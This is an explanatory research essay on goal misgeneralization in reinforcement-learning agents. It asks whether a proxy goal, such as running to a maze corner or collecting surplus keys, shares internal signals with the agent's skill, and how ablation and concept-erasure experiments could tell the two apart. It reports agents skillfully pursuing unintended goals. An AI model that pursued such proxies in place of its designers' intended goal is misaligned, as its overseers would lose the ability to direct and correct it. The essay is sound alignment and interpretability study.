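# Entanglement of Proxy Goals with Competence in Reinforcement Learning Agents

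## What is a proxy goal, and when is it entangled with skill?

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The designers assign a number, the reward, to the outcomes they want, and over many attempts the agent learns to act in ways that earn more reward. It can still end up pursuing a different goal from the one they intended. For example, a simulated mouse might be trained in mazes where the cheese is always in the top-right corner. If the cheese is then placed elsewhere in a new maze, the mouse may navigate skillfully to the empty corner. The corner is a proxy goal, which is something that coincided with the intended goal (here, the cheese) in training and that the agent pursues when the two no longer coincide. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for the competent pursuit of a wrong goal in situations unlike those of training.

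The mouse has kept its skill, which here means the ability to reach a destination or finish a task, whichever destination it pursues. It still navigates well, but to the wrong place. The wrong goal should be easy to remove if it were stored separately from the skill, but the agent is a neural network, and no designer gave it a separate place to store a goal. The internal signals that draw it toward the corner may also carry part of its ability to get around walls. If so, goal and skill are entangled, and removing one damages the other.

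### Inside a trained agent

The agents in this research mostly play simple video games. At each step the agent receives the screen as an image and takes one action. Its policy is the rule that turns an image into a probability for every available action. Experimenters can draw actions at random according to those probabilities or always take the most probable action, and the results can differ a great deal. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested lightly trained agents on unseen levels of Miner, a digging game. The agents scored 5.1 times as much as random play when their actions were drawn at random from the policy, but below random play when they always took the most probable action.

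Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agents that much of the later work starts from. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training actor-critic networks, which have two outputs. The policy output, or actor, gives the action probabilities. The value output, or critic, estimates how much reward the agent will collect from the current screen onward. During training, the agent plays a few hundred steps, and PPO compares the rewards it received with the critic's estimates. PPO then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than estimated and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse, while limiting how much the policy can change in one round. It also corrects the critic. After training, the critic plays no part in choosing actions, but both outputs are computed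 from one shared network, so they use the same processed version of the screen.

That shared network is convolutional. It passes the image through a series of layers, each of which computes a stack of grids of numbers. Each grid is called a channel and typically responds to some pattern wherever it appears in the image, and the numbers in the grids are called activations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a maze agent in which one layer, about halfway through the network, has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations per screen. The activations change with each new screen, while the network's 3.5 million learned parameters stay fixed after training.

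Researchers study what activations do by changing them and watching how the agent behaves. Ablation switches off part of a network, usually by setting its activations to zero or to an average. Projecting out removes only the component of the activations along one direction. Resampling replaces some activations with those the network computes on another input, such as a maze with the cheese in a different place. A steering vector is a fixed difference between two sets of activations, which the experimenter adds or subtracts to change behavior without retraining.

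Goal misgeneralization appears only under distribution shift, when test situations differ in kind from training situations. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps in Procgen, a set of games in which a program generates a fresh layout for each level. That variety teaches an agent to handle unfamiliar layouts, but it doesn't separate the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner if the cheese is always in the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by treating both goals as reward functions. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there does not discourage the proxy. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of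 the best achievable intended reward by more than a chosen margin. An agent that meets almost only non-distinguishing levels can pursue the proxy everywhere and lose very little intended reward.

### What four agents did when the goal moved

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, clearing the obstacles as before. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and added a control, an invisible coin. The agent scored almost the same with the coin invisible, so it probably hit the coins it did collect by accident. The original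 agent was not quite so blind, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignored coins would have. (Random coin positions in just 2% of training levels already made the failure much rarer.)

An agent that runs to the end of the level may have the proxy goal of reaching the wall or of simply moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic's value estimates, however, peaked just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor and critic, two outputs of one network, had thus learned different proxies, which makes it harder to locate a single proxy goal in one part of the network.

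In the maze experiment, an agent that had only ever found cheese in the top-right corner ignored cheese in other places and went to the corner. Mini and colleagues found that a related agent, whose training cheese could lie anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right, went to the cheese in some mazes, to the corner in others, and in certain mazes to neither. A proxy goal can evidently coexist with the intended one.

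A second maze experiment removed position as a factor. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, which could be anywhere, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Later work suggests that this apparent preference for color over shape was more accidental than it looks. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and traced the preference largely to the image format. The network receives an image as three planes, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green planes. An agent may learn to detect the yellow line in either plane, and an agent that relies on green gets little signal from a red line. Changing only the random seed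 of the training run could change which plane the agent relied on. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape generally mattered more than color in their own mazes. The preferences were still orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

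In Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze, collects keys and uses one key to open each chest. Only opening a chest brings reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the bottleneck. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

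Langosco and colleagues sorted these proxies into kinds. They first called "move right" and "go to the top right" action-space proxies, because a simple tendency in the agent's movements stands in for the reward. The published paper splits these into directional and location proxies. The yellow gem is a case of ambiguous observation, in which several visible features mark the goal in training and the test separates them. Collecting keys is an instrumental goal, useful only for reaching the rewarded goal. The researchers did not ask how much of the agent's internal computation each kind of proxy shares with its skill, but the games give some reason to expect differences.

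Sharing between goal and skill seems most likely for "move right". CoinRun levels run from left to right, and nearly every useful jump is to the right, so a signal that favors rightward movement could be much of what gets the agent over a pit. Without it, the agent might not move at all. The corner of a maze is a less clear case, because the way to the top right often leads down or left for a while, and the network has to deal with walls in every direction. Sharing seems less likely still for the gem, because color only identifies the target, and the same route-finding could lead to a line as well as a gem. But some sharing may occur even here. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents a red line and a green line on a black background, those that preferred red lost some capability and those that preferred green did not. They suspected that the colors of the maze walls, or even of the mouse,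 were the cause.

Keys are a different case because the game requires one for every chest. An agent that stopped collecting keys could open no chests, even if its network kept goals and skills separate. A drop in score after removing key-seeking would therefore not be evidence of shared signals. To test for them, one would have to give the agent keys beforehand.

### Failures that are not goal misgeneralization

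An agent in a new situation may lose its competence, or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues show both outcomes with one agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skillfully followed that partner past every obstacle and accumulated penalties. Only the second failure involves a proxy goal. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, was among the first to draw this distinction, treating robustness of capability and robustness of alignment as separate dimensions.

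Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction into a test that compares two explanations of an observed path. Either the path came from an agent pursuing some reward, or it came from a "device", a fixed rule for reacting to what lies ahead. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the intended reward is low and the agent explanation makes the path more probable than the device explanation does. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the old goal position came from an agent, compared with 0.0674 for the path of a policy that got lost. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, so the results check the definition but do not diagnose a trained network. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

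In practice, people measure skill by scores, which need a baseline for comparison. In Keshari's CoinRun measurements, random play scored 3.28 points and a lightly trained agent scored 5.72 on unseen levels. An agent that still scores 3 after an edit to its network has therefore shown no surviving skill. The gap between trained and random agents is wider in the small mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, where a trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one needed about 96.

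Image classifiers fail in a way that resembles goal misgeneralization. A classifier that has seen wolves only in snow will call a husky in snow a wolf. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such habits shortcuts, which they define as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Shah and colleagues count the wolf case as goal misgeneralization, with "detect snow" as the wrong goal, and also count a skin-cancer classifier that responded to rulers in the photographs. Their category is too broad for studying entanglement, which requires a skill separate from the goal. The classifier uses snow as evidence for a label and has nothing left to do once it has chosen one. The only capability Shah and colleagues list for it is detecting image features, which is also how it detects snow. An agent with a proxy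 goal must still reach that goal, by finding a path or timing a jump, so it has a separate skill that removing the goal could spare or damage. Abdel Sadek and colleagues draw a similar line when they describe goal misgeneralization as a matter of shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. The gem maze is a borderline case because the agent uses color much as the classifier uses snow, but must still walk to whatever it has picked out.

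### What entanglement means

A proxy goal is entangled with skill when the internal signals that make an agent pursue the proxy also support its skill, so that removing them lowers competence. This can be tested by removing one piece of the network's activity, such as a few channels or one direction in the activations. The piece carries the proxy goal if the agent no longer favors the proxy in distinguishing levels after the removal. It supports skill if the same removal makes the agent worse at reaching destinations or finishing tasks. The goal is entangled only if both are true of the same piece. A channel that contains goal information along one direction and wall information along another is shared, but the goal is not entangled if projecting out the goal direction leaves the wall information usable. Entanglement is a matter of degree, since the loss of competence may be slight or total.

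The behavior described so far doesn't settle whether any of these agents is entangled, though it does suggest two separate parts, since the skill survives while the goal is wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes agents that are built this way. They plan with two learned models, one predicting what each action will lead to and one predicting the reward. If the reward model is wrong, an engineer can replace it and keep the other. Improving only the model that predicts outcomes may make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently toward the wrong goal. The agents of Langosco and colleagues have no such division. They are model-free, meaning that training shapes a single network from screen to action without a separate model of the game. Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far such networks plan toward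 goals that they represent internally. The definition that Shah and colleagues use doesn't require an internal representation of a goal, only behavior that fits one.

Two maze agents could behave identically, both running to the top-right corner, but work differently inside. One computes a target square and feeds it to a general route-finder. The other has thousands of small habits of the form "at a junction like this, take the branch that leads up and right", each of which supplies a bit of direction and a bit of route-finding. A comment under Mikulik's post proposes measuring capability by inferring the reward that an agent seems to pursue and counting how much training a fresh system needs to do equally well on it. That method would give both agents the same score because it depends only on behavior. Yet deleting the target square from the first agent would leave a working navigator, while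 deleting the habits of the second would leave very little. Telling them apart requires removing the proxy goal from the network and then measuring the skill that remains, and few experiments have done both.

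## How can removing a goal also remove a skill?

An agent could lose skill along with its proxy goal in at least five ways. Support for these comes mostly from theory and from experiments with networks that process text or photographs.

### Five ways to share signals

Suppose a few channels in a simulated mouse's network become active at a junction because the mouse's route goes right. If they activate on the way to both the cheese and the corner, they represent a direction rather than a destination. An experimenter who has only watched the mouse run to the corner could easily mistake them for the corner goal. Switching them off would keep the mouse away from the corner, but it would also prevent the mouse from turning right for any other purpose. Some direction channels in the maze agent may work like this.

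An agent may also use a proxy goal as a landmark. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO in a square arena whose invisible target was always in the top-right corner. The agents had a layer of 64 units that retained information from one step to the next, and some of these units were most active near the target. They resemble place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Such a unit marks the goal, but it may also help the agent locate itself, in which case removing it would make the agent get lost on the way to other destinations too. The recordings show only where the units were active, not what the agent could have done without them.

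In other agents, the proxy may be a default movement that obstacle avoidance corrects. Suppose an agent scores every action and takes the one with the highest score. Moving right has a default score of 3 and moving up a score of 1, and a wall on the right subtracts 4 from the score for moving right. The agent goes right until it meets a wall (3 against 1), follows the wall up (−1 against 1), and turns right again where the wall ends. If an experimenter removes the proxy by lowering the default score for moving right to 0, the agent goes up whether or not there is a wall, because 0 and −4 are both less than 1. Its network detects walls as well as before, but this no longer changes what the agent does.

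Some proxies are steps that the task requires, like collecting keys in Keys and Chests. In Liu and Borisyuk's experiment, the target lay at the end of a corridor. Whenever a shortcut through the corridor wall was shut, the agent had to go the long way round to the entrance. During training, units tuned to the entrance became more common, while the units tuned most clearly to the target corner became rarer. An agent that no longer headed for the entrance would fail, as would one that stopped collecting keys. Starting the agent inside the corridor would be like giving it keys beforehand.

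The last possibility is that the goal and the skill are unrelated but overlap because the network lacks space to store them separately. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if it gives them directions that are not quite perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) looked for separate features in two networks trained to write out routes through mazes, using solved examples and no reward. Each maze was given as a text list of open connections between squares, with a semicolon after each connection. One network had a clean direction for every connection. The other represented each connection with two features, one specific to that connection and a generic one associated with semicolons. A single direction fitted to detect a connection in that network would mix the two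 features, so editing along it would also disturb the generic one. Spies and colleagues think this is why earlier attempts to edit such networks failed.

### What a projection takes away

Let g be the direction in the activations that carries the proxy goal, and s the direction that carries some skill signal, such as which way around a wall is shorter. Both have length 1, and r is the cosine of the angle between them, so r is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. Projecting out g multiplies the activations h by the matrix P = I − ggᵀ, which subtracts from h whatever component it has along g. If the activations contain only the skill signal, in the amount a, then h = as and

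Ph = a(s − rg).

A later layer that takes its input along s used to receive the value a. It now receives a(1 − r²), because s·s = 1 and s·g = r. The fraction of the signal left is 0.91 when r = 0.3 (an angle of 73 degrees), 0.51 when r = 0.7 (46 degrees), and about 0.10 when r = 0.95 (18 degrees).

The drop is larger if the goal signal was also present. Suppose both signals have strength 1 and r = 0.7. Before the edit, the later layer receives 1 from the skill signal and 0.7 from the goal signal, for a total of 1.7. After the edit, it receives 0.51, or 30% of that total. If the two signals usually occurred together in training, the later layer will have adjusted to the larger total.

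Unless r is exactly 1, the projection weakens the skill signal without destroying it. A signal at a tenth of its original strength still carries the same information, and further training could train the later layers to amplify it. But an experimenter who edits a finished agent normally leaves those layers unchanged, so the agent may behave as if the information were gone.

Large cosines rarely arise by chance. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.125 for the 64 units of Liu and Borisyuk's agents and 0.006 for the 32,768 activations in the middle of the maze agent. Projecting out one random direction would weaken an unrelated signal by about 1.6% in the small network and by practically nothing in the large one. Superposition alone is therefore a weak explanation for a severe loss of skill after removing a single direction, though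 the losses add up when removing hundreds.

Looking for a more convenient goal direction g doesn't help. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes a method that penalizes concept directions that aren't perpendicular to each other. If the penalty dominates, the directions will probably become random perpendicular ones that no longer represent their concepts.

### Erasing whatever correlates with the goal

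In practice, experimenters have to estimate g from examples, such as thousands of maze screens labeled by whether the corner lies to the mouse's right. Researchers working on concept erasure study what such an estimate removes. Much of their work involves trying to delete attributes like gender from the activations of language models.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection. The procedure trains a linear classifier to predict the label by comparing a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. It then projects the direction that the classifier uses out of the activations and trains another classifier on what is left. Because several directions often carry parts of the same information, it repeats these steps until classifiers do no better than guessing.

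Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this procedure to find out what the language model BERT relies on when it predicts words. Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun or verb, took 264 directions and reduced accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing 264 random directions reduced it only to 90%. Removing grammatical relations took 738 directions and reduced accuracy to 7%, but removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12%, so most of the damage came from the number of directions removed. Elazar and colleagues then supplied the erased property as an extra input and retrained the layers that followed. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that erasing the relations had also removed other information. A classifier could also detect the beginnings of phrases in the activations, but removing that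 information did not reduce accuracy.

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the repeated rounds with a single formula. They proved that no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess if and only if every activation has zero covariance with the label, meaning that none tends to rise or fall with it. LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible average change to the activations. It rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the part that correlates with the label, and undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that simple projection is the special case in which the activations already vary equally in all directions and average zero.

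This guarantee also limits any skill that correlates with the goal. Let Z record whether the corner lies to the mouse's right, and S whether the right-hand branch is the correct one. The two are correlated because routes to a corner on the right usually lead right. After erasure, every weighted sum of the activations has zero correlation with Z, so it can capture only the part of S that is uncorrelated with Z. This part makes up 1 − ρ² of the variance of S, where ρ is the correlation between S and Z. As in the geometry, correlations of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95 leave at most 0.91, 0.51 and 0.10 of the variance.

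The actual loss can be much greater. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, constructed an example in which two useful factors have a correlation of only 0.3 with the information to erase. Exact erasure removes both factors completely because that information includes a noisy copy of each. An eraser that works on the activations alone can make them uncorrelated with a copy only by deleting the factor itself. Their method instead removes only directions whose correlation exceeds a threshold. In an agent, this would preserve more skill but leave traces of the goal.

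The estimate can even pick out the wrong features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied the case where the concept's label correlates with the main task's label. A classifier trained to detect the concept may then rely on features of the task. In the extreme case, it relies only on those features, and the first projection damages them while leaving the concept untouched. The equivalent in a maze would be a mouse that navigates worse but still heads for the corner.

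Newer erasers also try to protect the skill. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduce SPLICE, which requires the activations to keep their covariance with a chosen task. They tested it on whether a language model continues a sentence about a worker with "he" or "she", aiming to remove stereotypes (plumbers are men) and keep facts (waitresses are women). In Llama 3 8B, one additional point on a scale of factual maleness multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0. This fell to 7.7 after LEACE but only to 13.4 after SPLICE, and both methods removed the effect of stereotypes. SPLICE requires that the goal and the task not share a direction after rescaling. Holstege and colleagues also report that it sometimes fails in the middle layers of a network, and Mini and colleagues examined a middle layer of the maze agent.

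*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a task and an attribute correlate, no edit that preserves a linear signal for the task can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both in the data as a whole and among cases with the same task label. Its main example is a set of 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute is a chest tube, which doctors use to treat one. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The paper measures detection by the chance that a randomly chosen image with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. For a linear classifier, LEACE lowered this figure from 0.907 to 0.731. An eraser that compared images with and without tubes only within the same diagnosis lowered it less, to 0.865.

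Small neural networks trained on the edited X-rays lost much less, scoring 0.918 without LEACE and 0.897 with it. This offers only limited reassurance to someone editing an agent, because the agent's later layers are also nonlinear but have had no chance to adapt to the edit.

The more careful eraser needs all four combinations of tube and diagnosis, and only 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung. In a maze where the cheese is always in the corner, two of the combinations are missing. The label "the corner is on the right" then equals the label "the cheese is on the right" on every screen. An eraser is calculated from activations and labels, so it comes out the same for both, and removing the proxy goal also removes the intended goal. Experimenters can supply the missing combinations by generating as many distinguishing levels as they like. But an agent that was never trained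 on such levels may not have separate signals for the corner and the cheese.

A default movement causes a different problem. If a push to the right is equally strong on every screen, it has zero covariance with any label, so LEACE leaves it unchanged.

### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

If g and s are perpendicular, projecting out g leaves the signal along s intact, but the signals along g and s may still be dependent. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) gives an example in which the activations are spread evenly over a unit sphere. Two perpendicular coordinates of an activation are uncorrelated, but when one is close to 1, the other must be close to 0.

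The later layers matter more in practice. Networks like these commonly use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a unit might add a goal signal of strength 2 to a wall signal between −1 and 1, then apply ReLU. Wall signals of −0.8 and −0.2 produce outputs of 1.2 and 1.8, so the unit distinguishes the two walls. Without the goal signal, both outputs are 0 and the unit can no longer distinguish them, even though r was 0 and the projection did not change the wall signal. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, describe ReLU as a gate because it multiplies a unit's input by either 1 or 0, depending on everything the unit receives, including the goal signal.

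In this example, setting the goal signal to its average would have been better than setting it to zero, because an average near 2 keeps the gate open. Unlike simple projection, LEACE preserves averages, so a skill may survive one kind of removal but not another.

Gates can also hide a goal from an eraser. Suppose a mouse faces left or right at random, the corner is on the left or right at random, and a unit is active when the two differ, as a signal to turn around. The unit's activity is uncorrelated with the corner's side, so a linear eraser does not remove it, but combining it with the mouse's heading recovers the corner's side exactly. He et al. use a similar example with two coin flips, and found that real networks hide a great deal of information in this way. After LEACE had erased attributes such as smiling from representations of face photographs, linear classifiers scored 0.54 to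 0.55 on new images, barely above guessing, while small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

### Why training may leave them together

Reward depends on what the agent does, not on how its network computes the action. Suppose the score for turning right is w₁a + w₂b, where a is 1 if the corner is on the right and b is 1 if the cheese is. Since a and b are equal in every training level, the score is (w₁ + w₂)a. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 therefore produce the same behavior and reward. Each update also changes both weights by the same amount, so if they start small, they end up about equal.

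The same reasoning applies to a goal and a skill. An agent that always goes to the corner can do as well with one signal for "around this wall toward the corner" as with separate signals for the wall and the corner. It would need separate signals only if it sometimes had to get around the same wall to reach somewhere else.

Pressure to save energy can even favor representing two variables in the same units. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, analyzed networks whose activations cannot be negative and which minimize the size of their activations and weights. In such networks, two variables get separate units if the data contain all combinations of their extreme values. If a combination is missing, a mixed unit can work with lower activity. In one example, removing a single data point switched the network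 from separate units to mixed ones, whereas correlations that left the extreme combinations in place had much less effect. Dorrell and colleagues use this to explain why cells that code for an animal's position respond to rewards in some experiments and not in others. Applied to agents, the theory predicts that units will mix cheese and corner if the two always coincide. It also suggests that a few mazes with the cheese in the opposite corner would do more to separate them than many with the cheese slightly out of place. But the prediction depends on the pressure to save energy. Without it, units in one of the experiments did not specialize even when the variables were independent.

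Training an agent on varied goals should help keep its skills separate from any one goal. Saxe and colleagues trained a network to connect seven kinds of input to seven kinds of output, but used only four outputs for each input. The middle of the network took part in all 28 trained connections and each outer part in just four, so the middle learned faster, and its weights grew about 2.6 times as much. The network then handled the 21 connections it hadn't been trained on. If the outputs were destinations, the middle would be a route-finder shared by all of them, and each destination would have its own small outer part. With only one destination, a general route-finder wouldn't have this advantage in learning speed. However, Saxe and colleagues set by hand the gates that turn parts of the network on and off, whereas an agent would have to learn them.

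Work on image recognition supports the idea that a model is more likely to represent concepts separately if it has to reuse them in new combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a model can handle new combinations of familiar concepts only if changes in different concepts move its representation in perpendicular directions. An agent that has to reach familiar kinds of destinations in unfamiliar mazes must do something similar, while an agent with a single fixed destination does not.

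Designers could also add a training objective that rewards separation directly. The usual objectives try to make the parts of a representation independent of each other. In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) point out that this cannot work for features that are correlated in the training data. Their alternative requires independence only when other features are held fixed, and agents trained with it coped better when the correlations changed. It still needs levels in which one feature varies while the other stays the same, and there are no such levels if the cheese is always in the corner of the maze.

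## What would an experiment have to measure to show entanglement?

If a mouse stops running to the corner after an edit to its network, it may have lost the goal, or it may have lost the ability to get there. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that ability can confound behavioral measures of goals for this reason. An experiment on entanglement therefore has to measure both how often the agent still pursues the proxy after each edit and how well it gets to whatever destination it does pursue.

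### Choosing the levels

Levels where the proxy and the intended goal agree, as they did in training, show whether the agent still manages its usual task, but not which goal it is pursuing. Levels where the two goals differ show which one it pursues. Levels without the goal object show what the agent can do when that object can't attract it, and the unedited agent's score on these levels is the baseline for the edited agent. Langosco and colleagues used a version of this design in CoinRun. They counted agents that died or got stuck when the coin was in its usual place, and agents that missed the coin when it was elsewhere. They used an invisible coin as their baseline.

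If an edit removes an agent's only goal, the agent may stand still even though it can still navigate. To measure its skill, the experimenter has to give it somewhere to go. This is easy if the agent also pursues the intended goal to some extent, as one of the maze agents does. Otherwise the experimenter can try retargeting, which means making the agent use its existing skill to reach a destination the experimenter chooses. Training the agent on a new goal is riskier, because the training might rebuild a skill that the edit destroyed.

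Different measures of skill can also disagree. Arghal and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B steer through mazes written out as text. In one test, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal, and the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. Compared with the same mazes without the key, the model chose a slightly larger share of optimal moves (76.0% against 74.3%) but reached the goal less often (71.4% against 75.5%). With about 100 runs of each kind, differences this small could be due to chance. Still, an experimenter who chose the measure after seeing the results could report either a gain or a loss in skill.

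The levels also have to be equally hard. The model's share of optimal moves fell as the mazes grew larger and had more walls, so a longer route in the distinguishing levels could look like a loss of skill. Arghal and colleagues mirrored and rotated mazes to change the layout without changing the difficulty, and found no significant change in performance. Mirroring a maze from left to right would also move the cheese out of the top-right corner, turning a training maze into a distinguishing level with a route of the same length. But a mouse that had always started at the bottom left would then start at the bottom right, and that alone might hurt its performance.

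### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a mouse was trained in mazes where the cheese always lay just behind a solid gem, so it had to walk around the gem to reach the cheese. It now goes to the gem when the gem and cheese are apart, and to the cheese when there is no gem. An experimenter edits the mouse's network to remove the proxy goal of reaching the gem. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented example | Cheese behind gem: reaches cheese | Gem and cheese apart: goes to gem | Gem and cheese apart: goes to cheese | No gem: reaches cheese |
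|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 95% | 85% | 10% | 90% |
| Random play | 10% | 9% | 9% | 11% |
| Clean removal of the goal | 92% | 7% | 83% | 89% |
| Loss of both goal and skill | 14% | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| Blindness to the gem | 25% | 7% | 83% | 90% |
| No effect because of backups | 94% | 84% | 11% | 90% |

Three of the four outcomes almost eliminate trips to the gem, so counting trips does little to distinguish them. Mazes without a gem can distinguish a clean removal from a loss of both goal and skill. The mouse reaches the cheese in 89% of these mazes after a clean removal, but does little better than random play after losing both.

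A mouse that can no longer detect the gem still navigates well unless the gem blocks its path, in which case the mouse keeps walking into it. An experimenter would mistake this blindness for a loss of skill after testing only mazes of the training type, or for a clean removal after testing only the other mazes. If the gem weren't solid, none of these mazes would expose the blindness, and the experimenter would need another task in which the gem mattered.

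If nothing changes, the network may have backup circuits, or the edit may have missed the goal altogether. Switching off several candidate parts, first separately and then together, can help distinguish these cases. If the mouse keeps going to the gem after either of two edits but stops after both, either part was enough to produce the behavior. Arghal and colleagues found something similar when they replaced activations in their language model with those from a maze where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. Replacing them in one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while replacing them in all layers always did. The move also stayed the same in 144 control runs where it should have. This suggests that the information that determines the move is probably spread over several layers.

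### Damage that looks like entanglement

When goal and skill disappear together, the edit may simply have damaged the network by pushing activations outside their normal range. Suppose a channel has an activation of 6 when the corner is on the mouse's right and 4 when it is on the left. Setting the activation to 5 removes this information, but setting it to 0 does something else. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place such edits on a scale where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. If a is the activation on the current screen, b the activation on a matching screen with the opposite answer, and v the value that the experimenter sets, the dose is

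λ = (a + b − 2v) / (b − a).

Zeroing gives a dose of −5 when the corner is on the right and 5 when it is on the left, and both amount to five times the normal signal for "left". The later layers receive this exaggerated signal on every screen, so if the mouse then runs into walls, that is no evidence that the channel carried the mouse's skill. Setting activations to their average is safer, but not for every screen, because where a and b are close together, an average slightly off their midpoint is still a large dose.

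Resampling uses natural values but can combine them in unnatural ways. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of two activations whose natural values fill a circle of radius r. If one input produces (r, 0) and another produces (0, r), an experimenter who takes the r from each gets (r, r), which lies 1.41r from the center, outside the circle. Unnatural combinations can activate units that are normally inactive. In a small network that Grant and colleagues built by hand, a steering vector changed the output as intended, but in one of two cases it did so only through a unit that no natural input activated. How often this happens in trained networks is in dispute, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes.

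Later parts of a network may also do worse because an ablation has changed their input, which *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) calls downstream breakage. If a mouse loses its skill when the experimenter sets a channel to zero, but not when they replace its values with an average or resampled values, breakage is the more likely explanation. Losing the skill under all three ablations is better evidence of entanglement.

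The experiment needs random edits of equal size as a control. If they also cut the mouse's success in gem-free mazes from 90% to 15%, the drop after the original edit isn't evidence about the gem. Projecting out one random direction among 32,768 activations is too weak a control, because it does almost no harm and any targeted edit would look special by comparison. A fairer control changes other active channels by the same total amount. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a control of this sort for edits to a language model's activations at one position in a text. The same edits at the next position pushed activations about as far from normal but had a very different effect on the model's expressed confidence, so general disruption couldn't explain the result.

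### Goals and skills that only seem to survive

When one part of a network is edited, other parts can compensate and hide the edit's effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which removing one attention layer, which combines information from different words, increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures this compensation by subtraction. If a component adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3.

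Ahmad and colleagues argue that a part that seems to switch on as a backup is often a counterweight that was already active. Suppose some channels push the mouse toward the gem with a strength of 10, and another part responds to them by pushing back with a strength of 4, leaving a net push of 6. Switching off the channels also ends the response, so the push falls by 6 instead of 10, and the channels seem less important than they were. An experimenter can distinguish the two explanations by weakening the channels' signal in steps. A counterweight changes in proportion to the signal, while a backup stays at its usual level until the signal drops below some threshold. In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 candidate parts changed in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. This evidence comes from language models, mainly on this one task, and game-playing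 agents may work differently.

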